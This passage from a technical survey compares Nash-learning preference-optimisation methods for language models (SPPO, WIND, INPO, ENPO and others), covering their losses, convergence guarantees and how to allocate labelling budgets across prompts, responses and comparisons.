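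The damage from using the wrong constant depends on the step size. Without the penalty, the best fit to targets t(y) that are too high has log-ratios of the form

ℓ(y) = t(y) − λ exp(ℓ(y)),

where λ is the same for every response to the prompt. (This follows from minimising the expected squared error subject to the new probabilities summing to one.) The correction is largest for the responses whose probability rises most, so the fitted policy changes less than it should. In the example with η = 10, log Z is 5.087. If training uses η/2 = 5 instead, A's fitted probability is 0.67, while the exact update gives 0.68. With η = 1000 the targets are out of reach, and this analysis of the best fit says little about actual training.

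Yang and colleagues assume only that log Z is bounded and do not say what value they used in their experiments. They built their code on SPPO's and report changing only the objective and the sampling, so they may have kept SPPO's constant.

### What the finite-sample theorem guarantees

The lemma has no sample size, but Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem that does. After T rounds with M prompts each, with high probability, the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the latest policy is at most the sum of three terms:

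- the initial divergence divided by (1+βη)^T
- 2δ/β, where δ is the largest difference between the judge's probability and the true one for any pair
- a sampling error that falls roughly as 1/√M, apart from logarithmic factors.

The initial divergence fades at the same rate as under the exact update. The judge's error does not fade, however much data there is. With β = 0.1 and a judge that is wrong by up to 0.05, this term alone is 1, which is a large KL divergence. (In the example, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the starting policy is only about 0.04.)

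Halving the sampling error takes about four times as many prompts per round, so reaching an accuracy of ε takes a number of response pairs per round proportional to 1/ε². The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so the total number of responses also grows roughly as 1/ε². Yang and colleagues count 2MT responses and MT comparisons. Their formula for the total number of responses seems to omit the effect of βη on the number of rounds. Including it multiplies the total by about 1/(βη), or 100 when β = η = 0.1, without changing the dependence on ε.

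The constant in front of 1/ε² is much more troubling. It includes

C₁ = C_π · exp((2/β)(δ + (1+βη)L₀/η + 1)).

C_π measures how much more probable some responses are under the equilibrium or the trained policies than under the reference model. L₀ is the most that changing the model's parameters can change the score of a response. With β = η = 0.1, a perfect judge and L₀ = 1, the exponential is about 10^96. Even with L₀ = 0, it would be about 5 × 10⁸. The required number of samples is proportional to C₁, so the theorem describes how the error changes with more data but can't be used to estimate how much data a real model needs.

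The exponential arises because WIND collects labels for responses that the current policy generates, while the theorem requires accurate win rates for responses that are likely under the equilibrium policy. If the current policy almost never generates one of these responses, WIND collects almost no labels for it. The proof must cover the worst case, in which earlier errors have made a good response extremely rare, and C₁ bounds how rare it can become.

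The theorem also relies on strong assumptions about training. Each round must find the exact minimiser of the loss on its data, whereas Yang and colleagues' experiments used SPPO's very low learning rate. The model must be able to represent the exact update, and its scores and log Z must be bounded. The loss must also satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the gap between the current and lowest possible loss, for some positive μ. This rules out flat regions where training could stop early.

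Yang and colleagues cite work showing that the condition holds for over-parameterised networks, which have more than enough parameters to fit their training data. But the sampling error contains 1/μ, so the bound is useful only if μ does not shrink too quickly as the dataset grows. A network that can fit every training label can also fit the noise in those labels, and a positive μ for each dataset does not by itself prevent this.

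### What the two guarantees leave open

Wu and colleagues' 1/√T convergence theorem for SPPO does not cover the sampling scheme. They assume that each round reproduces the exponential update perfectly, using the true win rates and the true log Z, so neither the number of responses K nor the replacement of log Z by η/2 appears in the result. The theorem also concerns the average policy with a shrinking η, whereas their experiments evaluated the latest policy with η = 1000.

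Yang and colleagues call their guarantee stronger because it applies to the latest policy and accounts for the number of samples. Both points are fair, but the theorems also concern different equilibria. SPPO's theorem bounds how much a rival could gain in the game without a penalty, while WIND's bounds the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium. A policy can be exactly at the penalised equilibrium and still lose slightly more than half its comparisons to a rival, as in the example with β = 0.1.

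Neither theorem shows whether K = 2 is better than a larger K for the same compute. SPPO's theorem treats the win rates as known, so it leaves out the error from estimating them. WIND's theorem includes sampling error, but its bound depends on the worst-case squared loss and gradient, not on the variance of the labels. If each label were the average over four opponents instead of the result against one, the worst case could be just as bad, and the theorem would give the same bound for the same number of prompts. The example of A shows that extra opponents do help when the number of draws is fixed, so the bound's failure to reflect this is a limitation of the proof.

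The experiments do not isolate the effect of the number of responses drawn either, because WIND and SPPO also use different penalties.

### Single random opponents in bandits and policy gradients

Comparing an option with one random opponent is older than language model training. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses two options from a fixed list and observes only which one wins. An option's Borda score is its average probability of beating another option drawn uniformly at random. To estimate it, the learner can pair the option with a random opponent and record a 1 for a win and a 0 for a loss. The expected result is the Borda score, so a single comparison gives an unbiased estimate. This turns the problem into an ordinary bandit problem, in which each option has a noisy reward.

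The win rate p(y) is a Borda score with opponents weighted by the policy, and the weights can change the ranking. In the example, the uniform Borda scores are 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.35 for C. B ranks first because it beats C so heavily, but it drops to second under the policy's weights because A is a more common opponent than C. In the bandit setting, unlike with a language model, the list of options is short, so the learner can test each one hundreds of times, average the results directly, and stop testing an option once it is clearly worse than the others.

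A closer parallel comes from Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They study a policy-gradient method for the penalised game that, like WIND, draws two responses to each prompt and makes one comparison with a hard label v. Apart from a limit on extreme values, the contribution of each pair to the update is

[v − 1/2 − β(ℓ_ref(y) − ℓ_ref(y′))] · (∇ log π(y) − ∇ log π(y′)),

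where ℓ_ref is the logarithm of a response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model. If y wins, the update makes it more probable and y′ less probable, unless y has already moved too far from the reference model relative to y′. Averaged over random pairs, this is proportional to the gradient that the true win rates would give. The method needs no value for log Z, and there is no regression to finish in each round, because noise averages out over the pairs in a batch and over successive updates.

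Tiapkin and colleagues count comparisons explicitly. They measure accuracy by ε, the most that a rival could gain in the penalised game. With one prompt and a separate parameter for each response, reaching an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons. For a more general model with many prompts, which is closer to language model training, their bound rises to 1/ε⁴, although under stronger assumptions about the reference model it is again 1/ε². Because ε is defined this way, these rates are not directly comparable with WIND's.

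Their analysis also shows that noise causes a problem that does not arise when the objective is fixed. Each update changes the policy, and since the policy supplies the opponents, it also changes the win rates that the next update has to estimate. The proof controls the resulting error only if the number of pairs per update grows in proportion to the number of updates so far and β is large enough. Tiapkin and colleagues do not know whether the method itself requires a large β or only their proof does, but in their experiments with small β, policies sometimes got worse during training.

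The proximal-point method removes the condition on β. It divides training into stages and, in each one, penalises the policy for moving away from both the reference model and the previous stage's policy. The second penalty makes each stage's game easier to solve. Because this penalty uses a new policy after every stage, the final policy still approaches the equilibrium of the original penalised game. The number of comparisons still grows at the same rate with 1/ε.

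For language models, Tiapkin and colleagues use a version called Nash Prox, which replaces the separate stages with a slowly moving average of the model's weights. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a separate 27-billion-parameter model as the final judge. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons against Online IPO and 53.4% against Online DPO. Online IPO uses essentially the same pairwise update without the moving-average penalty, so the first result is evidence that the penalty helps. All three methods train on pairs, so the results do not show whether more opponents per response would have helped.

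## Regression on the difference between two responses

SPPO and WIND fit the log-ratio of one response at a time, so both need a value for log Z, which is intractable. Another family of methods fits the difference between the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt. The equation for each response contains the same log Z, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces INPO, which uses this cancellation. In its basic form, INPO draws two responses per prompt, compares them once and never estimates a win rate.

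### Cancelling the normalising constant

For the plain exponential update, subtracting the equation for y′ from the equation for y gives

log(π′(y)/π(y)) − log(π′(y′)/π(y′)) = η(p(y) − p(y′)).

In the three-response example with η = 1, A has a log-ratio of 0.039 and a win rate of 0.54, while C has a log-ratio of −0.071 and a win rate of 0.43. The log-ratios differ by 0.11, and so do the win rates.

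INPO looks for the equilibrium of the penalised game, and its exact update is

π′(y) = π(y)^(1−βη) · π_ref(y)^(βη) · exp(η p(y)) / Z.

This is close to WIND's update when βη is small. The difference is that INPO measures the penalty at the old policy and WIND measures it at the new one. To keep the formulas short, let

h(y) = log(π′(y)/π(y)) + βη log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Without a penalty, h(y) is the log-ratio. Under the exact update, h(y) = η p(y) − log Z, so h(y) − h(y′) = η(p(y) − p(y′)) for any two responses y and y′.

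Working with differences loses no information, because they determine the ratio between every two probabilities, and the probabilities must sum to one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, among policies that can produce the same responses as the reference model, only the exact update matches every difference. Unlike WIND's targets, these differences require no choice of constant.

### Replacing two win rates with one label

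The ideal loss is the average of (h(y) − h(y′) − η(p(y) − p(y′)))² over pairs from the current policy. It still contains two unknown win rates. INPO replaces their difference with 1/2 and always subtracts the loser from the winner:

(h(winner) − h(loser) − η/2)².

(Zhang and colleagues write the target as 1/(2η) because their η is the inverse of the one used here.) In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, the judge picks a winner, and training minimises this loss to produce the next policy.

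Regressing on the difference does not obviously recover win rates. Let v be the hard label for y. The target for h(y) − h(y′) is then η(v − 1/2), which is η/2 if y wins and −η/2 if it loses. For a given pair, the target's mean is η(P(y beats y′) − 1/2), which depends only on the head-to-head result and ignores every other opponent, so the conditional-mean lemma behind WIND does not justify the loss. A regression that could fit any value to any pair would learn head-to-head results instead of win rates. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), who introduced the replacement in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, call the equivalence "not completely trivial" for this reason.

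Yet the equivalence holds. Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 6 says that, for every candidate policy, the two losses differ only by a constant that does not depend on that policy. They prove it by expanding both losses. A decomposition of the judge's probability shows more directly why it is true:

P(y beats y′) − 1/2 = (p(y) − 1/2) − (p(y′) − 1/2) + r(y, y′).

The remainder r is the part of the head-to-head result that the two win rates don't explain. If we hold y fixed and average over y′, the left side becomes p(y) − 1/2. On the right, p(y′) − 1/2 averages to zero because the average win rate is 1/2. So r must average to zero over y′ for every y, and by the same argument it averages to zero over y for every y′.

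When we expand INPO's loss, the label appears together with the new policy only in the cross term,

−2η E[(h(y) − h(y′))(v − 1/2)].

In the cross term, we can replace v by its mean, P(y beats y′), and insert the decomposition. The remainder then contributes E[h(y) r(y, y′)] − E[h(y′) r(y, y′)]. The first expectation is zero because, for fixed y, h(y) is constant and r averages to zero over y′. The second is zero by the same argument with y′ fixed. The cross term therefore equals that of the ideal loss. The term (h(y) − h(y′))² is the same in both losses, and the squared target does not involve the new policy.

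The proof works because h(y) − h(y′) is the difference of two numbers, each of which depends on only one response. A function that could assign any value to each pair could correlate with the remainder and fit part of it.

### The pair A and C

A has a higher win rate than C, even though it loses 60% of their comparisons. The table shows how the regression handles this conflict, with y as the first response in each pair.

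| Pair | Share of all pairs | Mean target | Difference the regression fits | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 0.20η | 0.06η | 0.14η |
| A and C | 20% | −0.10η | 0.11η | −0.21η |
| B and C | 12% | 0.40η | 0.05η | 0.35η |

The other 38% of pairs contain the same response twice, so their difference is zero under any policy.

Training on only the pairs of A and C would lower A relative to C. But no policy can match all three mean targets, because if A is 0.20η above B and B is 0.40η above C, then A must be 0.60η above C. The best fit to all three, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs, gives exactly the differences in win rates.

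Counting wins gives the same result. In 1,000 pairs, A is paired with B 300 times and wins 210, and it is paired with C 200 times and wins 80. Overall, A wins 290 times and loses 210. C wins 120 of its 200 pairs with A but only 12 of its 120 pairs with B, so it wins 132 times and loses 188. Training pushes the winner of each pair up and the loser down, so A rises relative to C even though C usually beats A.

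The minimum is again very shallow. With η = 1, no penalty and hard labels, leaving the policy unchanged gives a loss of 0.2500, while the exact update gives 0.2462. Soft labels reduce these losses to 0.0332 and 0.0294. They cannot reduce the loss to zero because each label is the head-to-head probability, which still includes the remainder.

When two new responses are sampled for each prompt, a long response normally appears in only one pair, so the data for that prompt doesn't force a compromise between pairs. As with WIND, the averaging depends on the model treating similar responses to different prompts alike.

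### Where the two responses must come from

The remainder averages to zero only under the distribution that defines the win rates, so both responses must be drawn independently from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues call this condition crucial.

The regression would also be valid with independent draws from another distribution, but it would estimate win rates against that distribution. For example, uniform draws over A, B and C would make training favour B over A, in line with their Borda scores. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for this dependence on the sampling distribution for IPO, and separates its effect from that of the reference model.

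Pairing a response from the current policy with one from the reference model causes a different problem, because the regression's best fit then assigns each response a blend of two win rates, one against each source. The weights depend on which source generates that response more often. Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not meet the condition either, since they train on the best and worst of eight responses.

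Discarding pairs of identical responses has no effect on a difference loss, because those pairs contribute no gradient, but it would bias WIND's labels.

### What related methods regress on

INPO's loss extends identity preference optimisation (IPO), by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. IPO trains once on a fixed dataset and measures log-ratios against the reference model. Its target for the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's is 1/(2β), and its exact solution is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(p(y)/β), with p(y) measured against the policy that generated the data. Setting η = 1/β in INPO removes the old policy from h and gives the same loss. The solution is then a full best response to the policy that generated the data, limited only by the penalty. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeating such greedy steps is unstable, and INPO uses smaller ones.

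Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) propose Online IPO in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, which keeps IPO's loss but draws both responses from the current policy at every gradient step. The expected gradient is zero only at the equilibrium of the penalised game, and it points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play, in which the policy raises its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. In practice, they use soft labels, computing the loss once with each response as the winner and weighting the two results by the judge's probabilities. This has the same effect as using η(P(y beats y′) − 1/2) as the target.

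REBEL and Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) also cancel log Z, but they keep the win rates. Wu and colleagues describe REBEL as a regression on the difference between two rewards, which becomes a difference in win rates when the rewards come from preferences. DNO uses cross-entropy between the true and predicted differences in win rate. The practical version of DNO instead uses the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method derived from Bradley-Terry that requires only a label for which response won.

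| Method | Source of responses | Target for the difference | Needs estimated win rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Fixed dataset | 1/(2β) for the winner over the loser | No |
| Online IPO | Current policy at every step | 1/(2β) for the winner over the loser | No |
| INPO | Current policy at the start of each round | η/2 for the winner over the loser | No |
| REBEL, with preferences | New samples each round | η times the estimated difference in win rate | Yes |
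| DNO, as derived | New samples each round | A probability based on the difference in win rate | Yes |
| DNO, in practice | New samples each round | The winner's identity, through the DPO loss | No |

SPPO's win-rate estimate includes each response's tie with itself, which shrinks the targets by a factor of (K−1)/K when the loss fits one response at a time. The shrinkage disappears in a regression on differences over all pairs of the K responses. The two responses in a pair are also each other's opponents, so their head-to-head result counts twice in the difference between their estimates, which exactly offsets the shrinkage from the ties. Leaving the ties out would make the fitted differences too large by a factor of K/(K−1). With K = 2 and the ties included, the estimated difference is v − 1/2, which gives INPO's target.

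A difference loss also sends a gradient through both responses. Calandriello and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this to reduce the variance of the gradient compared with updating only one response. Even without that condition, the variance cannot increase, because the two-response gradient is the average of two gradients with the same distribution. One treats y as the response and y′ as the opponent, and the other reverses the roles. However, the benefit comes from using both responses, so SPPO's loss for a single pair has it too.

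Calandriello and colleagues tested these methods on summarisation with a 770-million-parameter policy. Online IPO won 62.1% of comparisons against the policy-gradient method of Munos and colleagues, which updates only one of the two responses. This result is consistent with the variance argument, but it does not isolate the effect of variance because the researchers tuned each method separately. The best penalty weights were 1.0 for Online IPO and 0.008 for the other method, so the two methods had different target equilibria.

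### Whether the winner becomes more likely

Wu and colleagues object that a difference loss only widens the gap between the winner's and loser's probabilities, which training could do by lowering both, as long as the loser's falls further. They cite Pal and colleagues (2024), who observed that DPO lowered the loser's probability and barely changed the winner's. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes a similar criticism of IPO, whose loss keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near its value under the reference model but does not keep each probability near its own reference value.

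Suppose a winner and a loser each start with probability 0.3, and all other responses share the remaining 0.4. If training makes the winner ten times as probable as the loser, their probabilities might become 0.545 and 0.055, or they might become 0.10 and 0.01, with the other responses rising to a total of 0.89. The loss for this pair is the same in both cases.

SPPO's loss for a single pair does distinguish them. With ℓ_w and ℓ_l for the log-ratios of the winner and loser, and a hard label,

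(ℓ_w − η/2)² + (ℓ_l + η/2)² = ½(ℓ_w − ℓ_l − η)² + ½(ℓ_w + ℓ_l)².

The first term on the right is a difference loss. The second is smallest when the log-ratios are equal and opposite, so it penalizes a fall in both.

At SPPO's usual settings, though, the resistance is slight. Suppose η = 1000 and both log-ratios have fallen to −20. SPPO's loss pushes the winner up with a gradient of size 1,040 and the loser down with one of 960. INPO's loss, without the penalty, gives both gradients a size of 1,000. At the first update, before any log-ratio has moved, the two losses have identical gradients. Wu and colleagues say that fitting each log-ratio directly explains why SPPO works better than IPO, but this calculation suggests that at such a large step size, the choice of loss can account for only a small part of any difference.

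Zhang and colleagues' uniqueness result partly answers the objection. If training covered every pair, the outcome with 0.89 on other responses would incur a large loss on pairs that include those responses, unless the increase was warranted. But real training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Online sampling also helps, because a response that has gained a lot of probability will tend to appear in the next round, where the judge can mark it down. Training on a fixed dataset lacks this correction.

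The winner's probability can also fall when the update is correct. B beats C 90% of the time, but the exact update lowers B's probability because B's win rate against the whole policy is only 0.48. More generally, the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the old policy equals minus the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. This average is negative after any change to the policy, so some decline among sampled responses is unavoidable. To tell whether training has gone wrong, one has to check which responses gained probability.

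### INPO's convergence rates

Zhang and colleagues prove two convergence theorems. Both assume that, for every response, the log ratio of its probability under a policy to its probability under the reference model is between −B and B. Let C be the larger of 1 and βB.

The first theorem concerns the average of the policies over T rounds. The amount a rival could gain against it shrinks in proportion to C/√T if η shrinks as 1/√T. The second concerns the latest policy. In each round, its KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium satisfies

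new divergence ≤ (1 − βη) · old divergence + 8C²η².

With a constant step size, the first term shrinks the divergence, but the second adds a fixed amount every round, so the bound never falls below 8C²η/β. If the step size instead decreases as 2/(β(t+2)) in round t, the divergence after T rounds is at most 32C²/(β²(T+1)), which goes to zero as T grows. Munos and colleagues obtained the same 1/T rate by drawing opponents from a mixture with the reference model, but INPO's constant is at least four times as large as theirs. INPO avoids the mixture, which is hard to sample from exactly, but it needs the bound B.

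These rates are of little use for predicting practical training. With β = 0.1 and C = 1, the second theorem guarantees a divergence of 1 only after about 3,200 rounds. Zhang and colleagues trained for three rounds with β = 1/600 and a constant η of 200. With those values, the bound's floor of 8C²η/β is at least 960,000, which is too large to be informative.

Both theorems also assume the exact update with known win rates. Proposition 6 shows that INPO's loss would produce this update with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Neither theorem includes the number of pairs per round, and Zhang and colleagues leave finite-sample analysis to future work.

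### Adding exploration to obtain a regret guarantee

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* provides the missing analysis by measuring regret, the total over all rounds of how much a rival could gain against each round's policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the policies are improving on average. The paper notes that iterative methods such as INPO had no guarantee that regret would grow this slowly, and shows that INPO can fail badly.

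The failure occurs in a constructed problem. With n samples per round, if 4n(T+1) is at most δ · exp(1/(4β)), then with probability at least 1 − δ all of INPO's first T policies stay a fixed distance from equilibrium. For δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, INPO can use about 1.8 billion samples without progress. If β is instead 0.1, the condition cannot hold even for one sample, so the result does not apply.

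The size of β matters because the penalised equilibrium is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(p(y)/β), where p(y) is the win rate of y against the equilibrium itself. When β is small, a response that is extremely rare under the reference model can still dominate the equilibrium. INPO, like WIND, gets almost no labels for responses that its current policy rarely generates. The lower bound for INPO is evidence that exponential constants like the one in WIND's error bound can reflect a real difficulty rather than a weakness of the proof.

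The proposed remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy, the explorer, to generate informative responses. Each round t has four steps.

1. ENPO draws t pairs, each with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and adds them to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
2. It draws t opponents from the current policy and compares every stored response with each of them to estimate its win rate.
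3. It fits the new policy to differences in these estimated win rates. An extra term rewards the new policy for giving high probability to recent samples from the current one, which keeps the two close.
4. It chooses a new explorer that generates responses on which the new policy could still disagree most with some alternative policy, relative to how tightly the existing pairs constrain that disagreement.

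The second step reintroduces the win-rate estimation that INPO was designed to avoid. INPO can replace two win rates with one label only because both responses come from the current policy. When an explorer supplies one of them, the remainder no longer averages to zero, so the head-to-head result would give the wrong target. Estimating each response's win rate against the current policy gives the right target but requires many more comparisons. By round 100, ENPO has stored 10,100 responses and compares each with 100 opponents, which takes about a million comparisons in that round alone.

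ENPO's regret grows roughly as √T, without a factor exponential in 1/β. The theorem assumes a finite set of candidate policies that contains the equilibrium and the exact update of every candidate that isn't very close to the equilibrium. The bound also depends on a coefficient that measures how hard the set is to explore. A variant called BENPO lowers the growth to log T, but it must solve a full game in every round using a learned model of the preferences.

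Searching over all policies for the best explorer is impractical for a language model, so the practical version, DENPO, uses an approximation. It trains on two responses per prompt and draws four more from the current policy as comparators. The experiments compared it with INPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct over three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with each setting repeated three times. The length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates below use GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The starting model scored 28.6%.

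| Step size η | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| 267 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 533 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| 1,067 | 26.8% | 47.9% |

INPO does slightly better than DENPO at the smallest step size but collapses at the largest, while DENPO improves as the step size grows. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by about two percentage points. DENPO's main advantage in these runs is that it tolerates large steps. That tolerance could come from the term that keeps successive policies close as easily as from exploration. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of either change from that of the sampling, since INPO drew eight responses per prompt and kept only the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest reward margins. The training judge was a reward model that scores each response on its own, so the preferences contained no cycles.

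## Dividing a fixed budget among prompts, responses and comparisons

WIND makes one comparison per prompt and SPPO makes ten. ENPO makes about a million comparisons in its hundredth round. Whether the extra comparisons are worth making depends on what causes the noise in a comparison and which resource is scarcest.

### Two sources of noise

A hard label for response A is random for two reasons: sampling picks the opponent, and the judge's verdict on that pair could go either way. Let P be the probability that A beats the opponent it happens to meet. The variance of the label v is then the sum of two parts:

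Var(v) = E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P).

The first part is label noise and the second is opponent noise. In the three-response example they are as follows.

| Response | Total variance of a hard label | Label noise | Opponent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.248 | 0.236 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.198 | 0.052 |
| C | 0.245 | 0.197 | 0.048 |

An exact soft label equals P, so it has no label noise. One soft label is as precise as the average of 20 hard labels for A, and of about five for B and C.

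The gain from soft labels depends on how unsure the judge is. If one response in every pair is certain to win, the win probability P is always 0 or 1, so there is no label noise and a soft label carries no more information than a hard one.

Repeated judgments of the same pair can measure label noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses and later judged some of the pairs again. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. If the two judgments are independent, they agree with probability 1 − 2P(1 − P), so 68% agreement implies label noise, P(1 − P), of about 0.16. For a response that wins half the time, that is about two-thirds of the total variance of 0.25. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and people could also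 answer "about the same". It also leaves out disagreement between people.

Asking the judge about the same pair again reduces only the label noise, while using a new opponent reduces both kinds of noise. For A, four verdicts on one pair give a variance of 0.071, compared with 0.062 for one verdict on each of four opponents. For B, the figures are 0.101 and 0.062. A comparison with a new opponent therefore reduces variance more, but it requires another response.

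### Two plans for 100,000 responses

Suppose there is enough computing time to generate 100,000 responses. One plan uses 50,000 prompts with two responses each and makes 50,000 comparisons. Another plan uses 20,000 prompts with five responses each and compares every pair, which takes 200,000 comparisons.

If every response serves as a regression target, both plans have 100,000 targets. With two responses per prompt, each target is estimated against one opponent and has noise variance σ². With five, it is estimated against four opponents and has variance σ²/4. We can compare the plans by adding up the precision (one divided by the variance) of their targets, so a target with variance σ²/4 counts as much as four targets with variance σ².

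| | 2 responses per prompt | 5 responses, all kept | 5 responses, 2 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Comparisons | 50,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Targets | 100,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Variance per target | σ² | σ²/4 | σ²/4 |
| Total precision, in units of 1/σ² | 100,000 | 400,000 | 160,000 |
| Precision per response | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Precision per comparison | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |

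If every response is kept, five responses per prompt give the same total precision per comparison as two, because each comparison adds information about exactly two responses. The precision for each response is proportional to K − 1, where K is the number of responses per prompt, so it is four times as high with five responses as with two. With a fixed budget of 50,000 comparisons, five responses per prompt would reach the same total precision with 25,000 responses instead of 100,000, but they would cover 5,000 prompts instead of 50,000.

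SPPO keeps two of its five responses, which cuts its advantage per response from a factor of 4 to 1.6 and makes it worse per comparison. But it only has to train on 40,000 responses instead of 100,000, and the winner and loser it selects usually have larger targets than a random pair would. Yang and colleagues' version of WIND also discards information because it trains on only one response from each pair, which halves its precision to 0.5 per response and 1 per comparison.

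The calculation assumes that every target has the same noise variance, but in the example, B's soft labels have about four times the variance of A's. Prompts also differ in how much they contribute to training. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a prompt whose responses produce little variation in the judge's preferences can contribute only a small gradient in DPO. A comparison on such a prompt therefore teaches the model little under either plan.

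The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. When two responses share a comparison, their errors are negatively correlated, because noise in the shared label raises one response's estimated win rate and lowers the other's. With two responses per prompt, the 100,000 targets therefore contain only 50,000 independent errors. With five, any two responses share one of their four comparisons, and the correlation between their errors is −1/4 if label noise dominates.

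This matters most for a regression on differences. Suppose hard labels are close to coin flips and the win rates fully explain the head-to-head results. The best estimate of the difference between two responses' win rates then has variance σ² with K = 2 and 2σ²/K, or 0.4σ², with K = 5, so each difference is 2.5 times as precise with five responses, rather than four times. However, a prompt with five responses also supplies four independent differences instead of one. When we count these too, the plans are still equally efficient per comparison, and the five-response plan is still four times as efficient per response.

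Soft labels break the independence assumption more seriously. The ten comparisons among five responses reuse the same five draws, so an unusually weak response raises the estimates of the other four together. Extra comparisons cannot average out this shared error, but a difference loss avoids it because errors common to two responses cancel. If the win rates fully explain the head-to-head results, one exact soft label gives the true difference between two responses, and comparing them with more opponents adds no information about that difference.

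### The value of more prompts

A precise training target for one prompt is useful only if what the model learns from it carries over to other prompts. Suppose the model must learn whether numbered steps improve answers. Let τ² be the variance of their true effect across prompts, and let s² be the noise variance in one comparison's measurement of that effect. With N prompts and c independent comparisons on each, the estimated average effect has variance (τ² + s²/c)/N.

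For a fixed number of comparisons, this is smallest when c = 1, so two responses per prompt are best whenever the effect varies at all. For a fixed number of responses R, the variance is

[Kτ² + 2s²/(K − 1)] / R,

which is smallest at K = 1 + √2 · s/τ. The first term grows with K because the plan covers fewer prompts, and the second shrinks because each prompt receives more comparisons. The table gives the expression in brackets for an invented effect with τ = 0.1, using s² = 0.25 for hard labels and A's opponent noise, 0.0124, for soft ones.

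| K | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.280 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.151 | 0.084 |
| 17 | 0.201 | 0.172 |

With hard labels, five responses per prompt give about a third of the variance that two give. With soft labels, five are worse than two, and the best choice, three, is barely better than two. A well-calibrated judge therefore removes much of the reason to use many opponents, because variation between prompts becomes the larger problem. Extra opponents can still help in some cases, and with B's opponent noise of 0.052, the best K is about 4.

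At the full budget, choosing between K = 2 and K = 5 makes little difference to what the model learns about common qualities. With R = 100,000 and hard labels, the standard deviation is 0.0023 for K = 2 and 0.0013 for K = 5, so either is precise enough to detect an effect of one percentage point. For a quality that matters in only one prompt in a thousand, R is effectively 100, and the standard deviations rise to 0.072 and 0.042.

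Two recent theoretical papers reach related conclusions about quantities that need no opponent. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) finds that, if new prompts are free and the total number of responses is fixed, sampling one response per prompt minimises the variance of its estimator. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, find the same for responses scored by a reward model. When each new prompt has its own cost, their bound favours (prompt cost / response cost)^(2/3) responses per prompt, so a prompt that costs eight times as much as a response would justify four responses. A refinement also accounts for how much rewards vary within and between prompts. Tang, Chen and He do not derive a rule for the number of preference labels.

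The formula for comparisons favours more responses than these results do, because five responses yield ten comparisons but only five reward scores. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies which pairs to label on a limited budget so that DPO produces the best policy. Its analysis draws each pair independently to simplify the mathematics, so it does not capture the dependence between pairs that share a response.

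The experimental evidence is mixed. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) varies the number of prompts while keeping the total number of labelled responses fixed. The table shows win rates against the starting Mistral model, as judged by one of the paper's reward models.

| Prompts used | Labelled responses per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
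| All | 2, sampled at random | 59.3% |
| Half | 4 | 60.3% |
| A quarter | 8 | 60.6% |
| 1/64 | 128 | 51.6% |

The results for two, four and eight responses differ by about as much as their reported uncertainties (0.6 to 1.1 points), and only the extreme allocation clearly fails. The best result, 62.4%, came from using every prompt and choosing two diverse and representative responses to label. The choice of responses to label therefore mattered at least as much as the number of responses per prompt.

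*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) finds a clearer advantage for ranking more responses per prompt. With the number of annotations held equal, this generally raised the average reward more than adding prompts did, even in supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates preferred responses. The paper's explanation is that a longer ranking is more likely to include a good response. This is a benefit of selection, so the result provides little evidence about noise in win-rate estimates.

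Research on search engines supports the opposite choice. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compares labelling one relevant passage for every query with labelling two, three or four for proportionally fewer queries. Ranking quality fell as the number of labels per query rose. The paper recommends covering more queries when labels are expensive, and increasing both queries and labels per query when a language model can supply labels cheaply. Relevance labels don't compare one passage with another, though, so this result bears only on the value of covering more prompts.

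### When the judge's probabilities are wrong

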